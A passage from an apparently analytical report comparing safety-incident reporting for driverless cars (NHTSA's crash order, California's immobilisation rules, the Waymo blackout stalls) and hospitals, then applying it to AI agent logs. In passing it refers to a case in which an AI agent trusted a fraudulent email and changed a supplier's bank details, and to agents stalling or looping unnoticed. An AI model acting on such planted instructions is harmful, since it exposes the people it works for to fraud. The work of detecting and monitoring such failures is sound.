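Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and NHTSA's approval for the order came up for renewal in 2026. NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported another three years of reporting but called for changes. In its reply, published on 26 May 2026, NHTSA kept the order as it was.

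Marsh (2026), the head of a company called Robo Shepherd, made the most direct request for near-miss data in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. Marsh asked for reports of any near miss that a system should have avoided and a separate category for "avoidance successes", in which the system prevented a crash. Marsh also asked for rates in miles per event, including one for "false stoppages", which would have been the order's first measure of a nuisance event.

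The proposal never defines a false stoppage, and it says that fewer miles per false stoppage means fewer unnecessary stops, when it means more. It would also exclude any crash in which another party hit a stationary vehicle that had not contributed to the crash, which leaves the manufacturer to decide whether its own car's stop contributed. An avoidance success is even harder to define, because someone has to judge what would have happened if the car had not braked.

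NHTSA cited the extra burden on industry, rather than these problems, as its reason for refusing to require reports of near misses or of successful interventions without an impact. It added that new types of report would conflict with its aim of concentrating on the types that had most informed its investigations.

The agency also declined to collect mileage. It wrote that the order is "an early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects and is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. If the agency needs a company's mileage, it can ask for the figure during an investigation.

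This distinction is weaker than it looks, because NHTSA says it also reviews the reports for trends, and a trend in raw counts means little without the miles driven. The agency gave the comparability of trends as a reason to keep the 30-second window. It can still learn from a single crash without knowing how far the fleet has driven, if the crash reveals an obvious fault.

Others have to get mileage data elsewhere. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's driverless vehicles in four cities had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The study also concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

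Consumer Reports was mainly concerned that NHTSA doesn't receive all the crash reports it should, and did not ask for near-miss reports. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal crash investigators got in touch. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed them to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to be required to find and report incidents.

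NHTSA replied that "notice" already covers information from any source. That does not answer the objection, because a company may receive no information about a crash at all. On its page about the order, NHTSA itself warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one without them because it hears about more. The present rule therefore makes the better-informed company look worse. This would be a bigger problem for near misses, since somebody eventually learns of a fatal crash but may never learn that a car almost hit a cyclist.

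Consumer Reports also complains about secrecy. A company may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Popa reports that Tesla redacted why its cars were stationary in the two fatal crashes. NHTSA answers that the law forbids it to release confidential business information and that it will continue to review what companies designate as confidential. The agency can still read the full accounts, so the redactions hinder its investigations less than they hinder everyone else trying to learn from the crashes.

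### What near-miss reports would cost

NHTSA expects companies to submit 9,574 responses a year, made up of 9,129 first reports and 445 updates. It estimates that each response takes about two hours: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. The estimated yearly total is 19,208 hours, at a cost to the companies of about $2.4 million.

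Suppose they also had to report ten near misses for every first crash report. The ratio is invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

9,129 × 10 × 2 hours = 182,580 hours a year

The total would be about ten and a half times what it is now. The extra labour would cost about $23 million at NHTSA's average of $126 an hour. That is a large increase for the agency to justify, but it averages less than one full-time employee for each of the 110 companies NHTSA expects the order to cover. The work would be spread very unevenly, because a few companies have most of the vehicles.

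The result depends heavily on which events qualify and how much work each report takes:

| Additional requirement | Reports a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten near misses per crash report, two hours each | 91,290 | 182,580 |
| The same, for automated driving systems only | 54,250 | 108,500 |
| Ten per crash report, five minutes each | 91,290 | about 7,600 |
| 300 per crash report, two hours each | 2,738,700 | about 5.5 million |
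| One monthly total from each of 106 companies, two hours each | 1,272 | 2,544 |

NHTSA is clearly right if there are 300 near misses for every crash, the ratio Wei and Heim cite, because nobody should ask lawyers to review 2.7 million near misses. But a short form that a car's own software largely fills in would add only about 40 per cent to the present burden, even with ten near misses per crash. This estimate optimistically assumes that each form takes five minutes, but automated driving systems already record a great deal. The form would work less well for Level 2 cars, because many of them record little and their manufacturers may not even hear about crashes.

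The option in the table that adds the fewest hours, about 13 per cent, is a monthly total, such as the number of times a company's cars stopped in a live lane for more than a set number of minutes, along with the miles driven. The total would show whether stops were becoming more frequent, and NHTSA could then ask for details, but it wouldn't explain any single event. The 13 per cent leaves out the time needed to build the software to count the stops and to agree on what a stop is.

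NHTSA has a better argument in the time it takes to read the reports than in the time it takes to write them. The agency says that dropping minor crashes lets it devote its resources to severe ones. Another 91,290 reports of near misses could easily obscure the few that matter, and the burden estimate does not include the time of the agency's own staff. This is a reason to collect totals and define reportable events narrowly, but it doesn't justify having no data at all.

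### The letter about first responders

On 8 July 2026, six weeks after the reply, NHTSA (2026) sent an open letter to developers of driverless vehicles. The agency said that over several months it had found "a clear pattern" of these vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The OECD's monitor filed this warning as one entry.

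In the letter, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, treated these events as serious in themselves. He wrote that a vehicle that gets in an emergency crew's way "ceases to be a minor software anomaly". He called the inability to recognise such scenes a functional insufficiency and rejected the excuse that they are rare "edge cases". He also told the developers to concentrate their resources on the problem and promised meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

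Most of the events on his list can happen without an impact, and the order requires a report only if there is one. NHTSA evidently found out about them in other ways. The order expressly preserves the agency's power to consider incidents other than crashes and to open defect investigations, such as the one it opened over braking by Cruise's robotaxis. A supporter of the present system could fairly say that the letter proves it works, because the agency noticed a pattern without requiring thousands of forms.

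But the letter doesn't give the number, rate or dates of the obstructions, so it provides no baseline for judging whether the developers' solutions work. California collects reports of stalled vehicles, but the federal order has no equivalent.

The letter also created no new duty. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, describes it as a call to action that names no company and sets no performance standard. A bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would require a hotline that answers first responders within 30 seconds, make vehicles leave a closed-off area within two minutes of an official notice, and direct NHTSA to set minimum standards for how vehicles behave around emergency crews. These measures might prevent many obstructions, but they would not require companies to count those that still occurred.

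### European and UN lists

A reporting rule can include events other than crashes, as European law does. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, separates critical occurrences, which involve a collision, from non-critical ones. Non-critical occurrences can include an emergency manoeuvre that prevented a collision, which is very close to the "successful automated interventions" that NHTSA declined to collect.

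The regulation's reportable occurrences include driving outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, failing to reach a safe stop when necessary, communication problems, certain problems involving a remote operator, and failed transfers of control. The UN's non-binding guidelines on validating automated driving contain a similar list.

If the robotaxi in front of the ambulance stopped because its software had failed, or if a remote operator tried to move it and couldn't, the manufacturer could report it under one of these headings. If the software was working normally and kept the car waiting, it is much less clear that any heading applies. The list covers what can go wrong inside the system and between the system and its operators, but an ambulance crew is outside both. A regulator who wanted to count blocked roads would do better to list them explicitly.

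The wider list doesn't necessarily give the public more information either. Popa notes that the Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance is sealed, just as the explanations in Tesla's American crash reports are redacted.

### The planned permanent rule

The current order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, and the proposal was still on the Department of Transportation's agenda in July 2026, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. Sidley expects the regulation to codify the order largely as it stands. If it does, a driverless car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything would remain outside federal crash reporting indefinitely. NHTSA refused in May to reopen the order's nature and scope, but has said that a formal proposal may give the public a chance to comment on them.

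A separate item on the same agenda may matter more for early warning. NHTSA intends to identify the driving skills that an automated system must demonstrate, and metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes" for each. Handling an emergency scene properly would be an obvious skill to include, and obstructions per million miles would be an obvious way to measure it. NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule, and Sidley doubts that the standards will be finished under the current administration.

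## How hospitals report near misses

NHTSA refused to collect near misses because of the extra work for companies. Hospital staff already do this kind of work on a large scale. England's national system received 829,300 records of patient safety events in the first three months of 2026, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). Of the incidents with a harm grade, 64 per cent caused no physical harm.

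### From a wrong tablet to a new shelf

In a hypothetical case, a patient on a surgical ward takes 0.5 mg of a blood thinner every evening. The hospital pharmacy labels his bottle correctly but fills it with 5 mg tablets, ten times his dose. The nurse checks the label against his chart and they match, but she notices that the tablets are pink and last night's were white. She calls the pharmacy, and he takes the right dose 20 minutes late.

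Before going home, the nurse fills in a form on the hospital's reporting system, choosing a category and describing how she spotted the mistake. Without her report, there would be almost no record of the event, because the patient's chart shows only that he took the right dose. The next morning, a safety officer reads the new reports and decides which ones need follow-up. A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner should be a high priority, even though the patient never took it.

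A pharmacist and a senior nurse then look for the cause. They find that the two strengths are stored side by side in similar boxes, and that the pharmacy's final check compares the label with the prescription but never the tablets with the label. The pharmacy moves one of the boxes to another shelf and has staff scan each box before filling a bottle. The safety officer then tells the ward what has changed.

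In some hospitals, small groups review the reports and look for causes. *Experience feedback committees* describes 20 such committees in French hospital departments, which reviewed 1,707 reports, or about 85 each. Of the reported events, 91 per cent had no harmful consequences, though three patients died and 11 suffered severe harm. Staff of the committee's own department wrote 86 per cent of the reports, so the reviewers usually knew the place where the event had happened.

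Feedback can be very simple. Emerson's hospital bulletin, *Last Week in Patient Safety* (2026), told staff that they had entered 99 safety events in one week of February, 53 per cent of them near misses. It also described a pharmacist who stopped a flu vaccination after seeing in the chart that the patient was allergic to that vaccine.

Many hospitals do less than this. AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a guide on a US government website, cites a 2008 study of more than 1,600 American hospitals, most of which had no robust process for analysing reports and acting on them. Doctors rarely file reports, and both doctors and other staff commonly give the lack of any response as a reason for not reporting.

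### Three classifications

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, publishes standard definitions and data fields called the Common Formats. AHRQ's *Dashboard Information* distinguishes three types of report:

- An **incident** reached a patient, whether or not it did harm.
- A **near miss** did not reach a patient. One of AHRQ's examples is a nurse who discovers a dispensing error while preparing to give a drug.
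- An **unsafe condition** makes an error more likely but involves no identifiable patient, such as an out-of-date medicine on a shelf.

"Reached" includes errors that the patient catches. If a nurse hands a patient the wrong tablet and the patient notices the mistake and refuses it, AHRQ calls that an incident, because the error exposed the patient to harm.

NCC MERP, an American council on medication errors, began work on a finer scale in 1996 and revised it in October 2022. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and B covers errors that did not reach the patient. Category C covers errors that reached the patient but did no harm, and D covers those that reached the patient and required monitoring or treatment to make sure they did no harm. Categories E to H cover increasing harm, and I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

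England has a single national reporting service, Learn from Patient Safety Events. It began in July 2021 and has replaced the National Reporting and Learning System, which closed on 30 June 2024. NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service* describes it as still in public beta. Its definition of an incident covers anything unexpected or unintended that "could have or did lead to patient harm", so it includes near misses.

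The three classifications would treat variations of the tablet case as follows:

| What happens | AHRQ | NCC MERP | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the two similar boxes before anyone uses them | Unsafe condition | A | Incident with no patients |
| The nurse notices the wrong tablets | Near miss | B | Incident, no harm |
| The patient refuses the tablet | Incident | B or C | Incident, no harm |
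| He swallows it and is fine | Incident | C or D | Incident, no harm |
| He swallows it and needs treatment for bleeding | Incident with harm | E or higher | Incident, graded by harm |

Three of the five rows have the same English grade, so the 473,479 "no harm" incidents in NHS England's quarterly figures include both errors that someone caught and errors that reached a patient without causing harm. It may be possible to tell the two apart from the written descriptions, but not from the published total.

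The American systems largely avoid the OECD experts' difficulty in identifying near misses objectively, because a nurse can usually tell whether a tablet reached a patient. But this test doesn't measure how much harm an error could have caused, so a mistake with a vitamin pill and a tenfold overdose both count as near misses if they are caught before reaching the patient.

NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to grade only the actual harm and not to speculate about potential harm. This keeps the grades consistent, but people also use them to help decide which incidents to look at first, so a near miss with a blood thinner could rank below a bruise. For incidents that involved no patient, this is partly remedied by a question on the form about whether there is an imminent risk of severe harm or death within two weeks. NHS England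 accepts that the answers are "subjective and speculative" and uses them for triage anyway. That seems right, since a rough guess about potential severity is good enough for deciding what to read first.

The English rules also count events similar to blocked work as incidents, though the AI Incident Database would probably consider them ordinary inconvenience. Examples include an outpatient clinic that overruns, so that patients need new appointments, and a faulty scanner that prevents several people from having their scans.

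Hospitals also count incidents differently, by cause. Staff record a patient's pressure ulcers as one incident if they came from the same mechanism, and as separate incidents if they didn't. By that rule, the Friday payments might be two events, because the agent's trust in a fraudulent email and its endless invoice check had different causes. Counting by cause is more work than putting several labels on one record, but it would prevent a fix for the endless check from appearing to close the whole case.

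### How someone caught the error

The nurse caught the error partly by luck, because the wrong tablets had passed the hospital's check, which was to compare the label with the chart. The terms "near miss" and "category B" don't show this.

In *Identification and classification of the causes of events in transfusion medicine*, Kaplan, Battles and colleagues found relatively little about causes in the event reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had received. They developed a method of causal analysis as part of MERS-TM, a new reporting system for transfusion medicine. Hospitals that use the system also record the step that protected the patient, called recovery.

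The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its definitions partly on this system. In CDC's *NHSN Biovigilance Component Protocol v1.3.1* (2011), an incident has one of four results. If the patient received the blood, the result is no recovery, with or without harm. If not, the result is a near miss, with a planned or unplanned recovery. A recovery is planned if it comes from a standard process or barrier designed to prevent errors, and unplanned if it happens by accident or through a "human lucky catch".

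Suppose two pharmacies each have 100 near misses in a year. At the first, planned checks caught 95 of the errors and five were caught by luck, such as a nurse happening to remember the colour of yesterday's tablets. At the second, planned checks caught 60 and 40 were caught by luck. Those 40 errors got past every planned check, and some of the next 40 will probably not be caught at all.

Recording recovery could also resolve the disagreement between the OECD's experts and the AI Incident Database over which interceptions count. Transfusion services record both planned and unplanned recoveries and label each one accordingly. The clerk who found the changed bank details on Friday had come to deal with a stalled agent, so her recovery was unplanned. If a permission check had refused the change, the recovery would have been planned.

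Near misses make up most of the events in these systems. They were about 90 per cent of the events in MERS-TM, to which 22 hospitals were reporting anonymously, according to *Getting the right blood to the right patient*. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Transfusion Error Surveillance System (TESS)* counted 50,925 errors from 2012 to 2016. Of these, 48,256 never reached a patient, 2,602 reached one but had caused no harm by the time of the report, and 67 caused some harm. That is about 720 near misses for every harmful event, more than twice the highest ratio that Wei and Heim cite. The ratio is high largely because the system counts errors from early in the transfusion process. About a third arose when staff collected blood samples, so staff had many later chances to notice them.

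### What voluntary reports miss

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, tested how much harm voluntary reports capture. They took the records of 795 adults who stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004 and used three methods to look for harm from medical care.

One method was to check the hospitals' own voluntary reports. Another was to run the Patient Safety Indicators, AHRQ's automated search of the diagnostic codes that hospitals assign at discharge. The last was to review the records with the Global Trigger Tool. A trigger is a clue that something may have gone wrong, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. Four reviewers who were not doctors searched each record for triggers and investigated any they found, and two doctors then reviewed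 the results.

At one hospital, a separate team led by doctors also examined all available information about the same patients. Classen and colleagues used this review as the standard for judging sensitivity, the share of harmed patients that a method identifies.

| Method | Harmful events found, all three hospitals | Sensitivity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
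| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

Voluntary reports covered four of the 393 events (1 per cent) and none of the 22 in which a patient needed life-saving treatment or died.

These numbers warrant caution. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study, and all the authors had ties to the institute. The three counts add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the paper counts each event under only one method. The definition of harm also includes complications that may have been unavoidable, and a nurse has little reason to file an error report about an infection that followed a properly performed operation.

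Later work nevertheless found similar results. Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) used the trigger tool at a large Texas health system and found that voluntary reports and the Patient Safety Indicators would have revealed less than 5 per cent of in-hospital harmful events. A 2016 review by Hibbert, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, put voluntary reporting at about 4 per cent of what trigger tools find.

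The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) did the most recent large American check. Its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, traced harm events the office had already identified among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, to see whether the hospitals knew about them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49 per cent of the 266 events and captured 35 per cent (94 events). It was unclear whether they had captured the rest. In 46 per cent of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

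This figure is much higher than the 14 per cent in HHS OIG's earlier report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, but it includes other forms of surveillance as well as incident reports. Record reviews flagged 54 per cent of the captured events and real-time monitoring 40 per cent, so much of the apparent progress may have come from hospitals looking for events instead of waiting for someone to report them.

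Hospitals usually did not act on the events they captured. The inspector general had enough information to track 48 of the 94 events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11. If the 48 are typical, about 8 per cent of all harm events led to a change.

None of these studies measured near misses. Reviewers can find a bleed in a patient's record because somebody treated it, but they would find no record of a wrong tablet that was returned to the pharmacy before the patient took it. Record review therefore cannot show whether hospitals capture a larger or smaller share of near misses than of harmful events.

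### Too many reports, too little learning

Critics of hospital reporting say it produces far more reports than anyone can use. The 829,300 events in England come to about 9,200 a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take nearly a hundred people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) analysed 326,672 reports from Pennsylvania alone. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, a 2016 article comparing health care with aviation and other high-risk industries concluded that hospitals had emphasised collecting reports too much and learning from them too little.

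The totals are also poor measures of safety. AHRQ PSNet notes that some hospitals celebrate a rise in reports as a sign of openness, while others celebrate a fall because they assume fewer things went wrong. Recording rates at English acute hospital trusts ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days in early 2026, but one trust is unlikely to be 14 times as dangerous as another. NHS England warns against reading a low rate as safe or a high one as unsafe.

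National totals can be even more erratic. AHRQ's Network of Patient Safety Databases (NPSD) collects reports that American hospitals share voluntarily through specialist organisations. It had more than 3.7 million records by the end of 2025, according to AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards* (2019). The *NPSD Chartbooks* page lists 481,300 reports submitted during 2021 but only 59,565 during 2022. The drop presumably reflects who sent in data and when, not an eightfold improvement in safety.

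Defenders of near-miss reporting can accept all of this, because a report can be useful without being part of a complete count. *Getting the right blood to the right patient* argues that near misses reveal possible weaknesses in a system while there is still a chance to correct them. The nurse's report showed the pharmacy that nobody compared the tablets with the label, and it would have been just as useful if no other nurse in the hospital had reported anything.

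This is a good reply to the complaint about missing reports but a weaker one to the complaint about volume, because nobody can learn from a report that goes unread. The French committees had a manageable number of reports because each dealt mainly with its own department. A national office doesn't have that narrow scope, so it depends on sorting the reports.

Software is beginning to help with reading reports. According to AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights*, the agency used AI to find common themes in 57,234 free-text reports that fitted none of its standard event types. The English service plans to use machine learning and to give reporters better feedback. But HHS OIG has criticised the American programme for not making full use of such technology. Finding a theme is also only a step towards finding a cause. The inspector general's count of 11 improvements from 48 captured events suggests that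 the main shortage is of people with the time and authority to make changes, which faster reading would not fix.

### What carries over to agents

The part of hospital practice that transfers best to AI agents is probably the trigger tool. An agent's logs are easier to search than a medical record, and companies could look for equivalent clues:

| Trigger in a hospital record | Possible trigger in an agent's log |
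|---|---|
| An order to stop a drug | A person stops the agent in the middle of a task |
| An antidote | Someone reverses what the agent did |
| An abnormal laboratory result | A regular supplier suddenly has a new bank account |

A trigger can fire when nothing has gone wrong, such as when someone reverses an agent's work after changing their mind or a supplier really does change banks. Someone still has to review what the search finds, and trained reviewers of medical records don't always agree. The Estonian study cites a review in which their average kappa was 0.65, somewhat below what Wang and colleagues got when coding agent incidents.

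A search for triggers also misses any failure that nobody thought to look for. Hospitals can guard against this by reviewing a random sample of records. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 20 randomly selected records every month for four years at a 650-bed Swedish hospital. A company could cheaply read 20 random runs of its agent each month, and because it knows the total number of runs, it could estimate a failure rate. AHRQ (2024) keeps separate formats for event reports and record review, and intends the latter for calculating rates.

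With AI agents, planned recoveries would be easy to count, because a permission check can log each action it refuses. If companies keep those logs, caught errors could be among the easiest kinds to find afterwards, whereas in hospitals they are the hardest.

Unplanned recoveries are harder to find in records. The nurse knew what colour the tablets should be, but no dispensing record would have shown that they were wrong. Similarly, the agent's log in the payment case would show an email, an instruction and a successful update. A trigger for new account numbers could have flagged the change on Thursday night, but someone had to call the supplier to find out that the email was fraudulent. If the clerk had corrected the number without reporting the problem, the log would show a routine edit.

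In a hospital, someone is at the bedside when a tablet arrives and can notice if it is the wrong one. An AI agent working overnight may have nobody watching, and the people who eventually notice its mistakes may be customers or suppliers who have no form for reporting them.

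## Stalls and blocked work

The most exact definition of a stall so far applies to driverless cars, probably because a car stuck in a traffic lane soon blocks the traffic behind it, while a software agent that gets stuck at night may go unnoticed until morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the definition on 28 April 2026, as part of the rules described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

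### When a car counts as immobilised

The California DMV defines a "vehicle immobilization" as an event in which a driverless car stops in an active travel lane of a public road, cannot continue driving, and has to be retrieved or driven by someone. The driver may be at the scene or control the car remotely in real time. A remote assistant, who can advise the car or give it a new goal but does not steer or brake, does not count as a driver.

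The definition doesn't require a collision, an injury or a complaint, so it covers events that NHTSA's crash order leaves out. For each immobilisation, the company must report:

- the date, time and place, and the car's identification number;
- the speed limit of the road;
- how many minutes the car was stopped before someone drove it;
- what had tried to move it first: the driving system, remote assistance or something else;
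- how it left the lane, such as on a tow truck or with a first responder at the wheel;
- whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, or interfering with an emergency scene;
- whether it was on rail tracks;
- whether other cars from the same manufacturer were stuck in a lane within 50 metres at the same time.

Several of these fields help show how severe an event could have been without asking anyone to speculate. A car stuck on rail tracks, or on a road with a 65 mph limit, could have caused a worse accident than one stuck in a quiet side street. Recording such facts partly addresses the OECD experts' difficulty in identifying near misses objectively.

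The field for minutes is less well designed. Under an earlier wording in the marked-up draft of California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the count ran until the car had left the roadway. In the final version, it ends when someone starts to drive the car. That makes little sense for a car that is towed away, and it omits the time a driver needs to get the car out of the jam it has caused.

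Companies that test cars without a driver must report every month. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies with a commercial service, such as Waymo, report every quarter, and only on immobilisations they have been notified of. Makers of privately owned cars can leave out when and where the car stopped. All of them must also report the miles their cars drove in autonomous mode, so the DMV can calculate immobilisations per million miles. NHTSA declined to collect the mileage it would need to calculate any rate.

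### System failures and hard braking

California also wants to know about two kinds of event that may not stop a car at all.

A system failure is a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. Companies report one only if a person took over because of it. During testing, that person is the test driver. After testing, it is the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions but can ask its driver to take over. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so its malfunctions produce no such report and may appear in the data only if the car gets stuck or crashes. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, system failure reports replaced the old "disengagement" reports because those included many routine or precautionary interventions.

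A hard-braking event occurs when the driving system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking at 5 metres per second squared for half a second would slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second, so it has to brake slightly harder or longer to meet the definition.

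The company must also state what type of object the system identified as its reason for braking, and one of the options is "no recognized object". That option is close to the "false stoppages" that Marsh asked NHTSA to count. Braking for nothing mainly endangers whoever is behind. Research cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) found that 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes in the DMV's reports from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

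But only companies with testing permits have to report hard braking, and the speed condition excludes slower city streets. A commercial robotaxi that brakes hard for no reason on a 25 mph street may leave no public record unless another car hits it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these staff signal the safest action but do not take control of the car, which normally then proceeds by itself.

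According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. In a hypothetical case, 20 assistants each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 40, while 60 requests arrive each minute. The queue grows by 20 cars a minute, so a car that joins after ten minutes waits five minutes for an answer. Asking for confirmation is sensible for each car, but many cars waiting at once can block traffic. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

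In early January, Waymo had still not said how many robotaxis had stopped, as the headline of Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) indicates. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and said that people had to move more than 60 cars.

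SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its account of the hearing that cars were manually retrieved at least 63 times, at least twice by first responders. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse cars with stops. A car that got stuck at three dark junctions would add three to Waymo's figure, so the number of cars could be much lower. The California State Assembly's paper understates the problem when it says that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot, which can't be true of all the cars that people had to fetch.

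Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long the cars were in the way, so people outside the company know only the minimum. Nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes each add up to at least about 53 hours.

Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings also look less impressive given that there were roughly 23 stops for every 100 dark signals crossed. This rate is crude, since some cars stopped in traffic lanes away from any signal and the two figures may not cover the same hours, but it is more informative than either number alone.

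### Which stops would count

The figure of nearly 1,600 does not use the DMV's definition, which did not yet exist. It counts "stoppage events", a measure from the state's other robotaxi regulator. A letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (2025) to Waymo dates the decision that expanded its data reports to 7 November 2024. A stoppage event is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, and advice from a remote assistant counts as help. The two definitions give quite different results:

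| What happens to a car in a traffic lane | Stoppage event? | Immobilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| It waits ten minutes, then finds a way forward without help | No | No |
| It waits 40 minutes for a remote assistant's advice, then drives on | Yes | No |
| It cannot continue, and a firefighter drives it away after one minute | No | Yes |
| It cannot continue, and a tow truck removes it after an hour | Yes | Yes |

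A car that later resumed by itself would therefore not count as immobilised, however long it had been in the way. About 96 per cent of the stops in the outage ended this way, so Waymo would have had to report only around one in 25 of them under the DMV's rule.

These might not include all the cars that hindered emergency services. If the car that held up the ambulance eventually drove off after receiving advice, the company would not have had to report it. The form has a field for this situation, but it applies only once a car is immobilised. The marked-up draft included a rule for driverless test cars that would have made blocking an emergency vehicle reportable in itself. The DMV dropped that rule along with the rest of the disengagement reports, which seems unfortunate.

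The form is also slightly inconsistent with the definition. One of its options for how a car left the lane is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant", but a car that a remote assistant can move does not seem to be immobilised. Companies might reasonably disagree about whether to report such a car, which would make their totals hard to compare.

A two-minute threshold is better at finding blocked work than the DMV's narrow definition, because a stopped car blocks the people behind it whether or not it will eventually leave by itself. The DMV's definition is easy to apply, since it depends on whether someone had to fetch the car, and it presumably captures the stops that cause the most trouble. Manufacturers had asked what "manual intervention" meant in an earlier version, and the final wording makes this clear. But a computer can apply a two-minute threshold just as easily. The best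 record would include every stop of two minutes or more in which the car needed help or someone else could not get past, and would state how each stop ended.

Cars have been stranded again since the rules came in. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes dozens of Waymos stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several caused traffic jams in November because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo's first quarterly report should include any cars towed from a traffic lane in July, but not those that drove out of the jam by themselves.

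### What 911 calls showed

Before 2026, the DMV knew about immobilised cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's paper. San Francisco had a better source in its 911 calls. In January 2023, SFCTA cited calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically when it asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. Some stops appeared to last minutes and others hours. The reported failures were concentrated downtown, at intersections, on bus and bicycle routes, and on the 12 per cent of streets that account for more than 68 per cent of the city's severe or fatal crashes.

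SFCTA thought the calls represented only a fraction of the stops. Most came late at night, when few people were around to notice a stationary car, and many who did notice would not have thought to call 911. The concentration downtown is hard to interpret for the same reason. The cars may have failed more often there, or there may just have been more cars and more people to see them.

A caller also can't tell why a car has stopped. In 2023, activists immobilised some cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. To someone on the pavement, such a car may look like any other stalled car, but an engineer would draw different conclusions from it.

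Like voluntary reports in hospitals, the calls were good enough to reveal a problem but useless for calculating a rate. One advantage they have over a company's own data is that a caller can describe a bus that could not get past the car, while the car's log shows where it stopped and for how long.

### Stalls in software

Each part of California's definition has an equivalent for software agents. The traffic lane corresponds to anything other people need, such as a shared file, a test server or a place at the head of a queue. Retrieval corresponds to a person having to stop the agent, restart it or finish its work. Deciding when an agent "cannot continue" is harder, because a stuck agent may look busy.

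| What happens | Clue in the log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop:** the agent repeats a step without getting any further | The same action gives the same result many times | The agent is properly waiting for something, such as a delivery |
| **Silent end:** the run stops without a result or a message | The last entry is neither a result, a handover nor a cancellation | The log itself is incomplete |
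| **Held lock or queue:** the agent keeps something that others need | It reserved a file long ago and has not used it since | Nobody else wanted the file |
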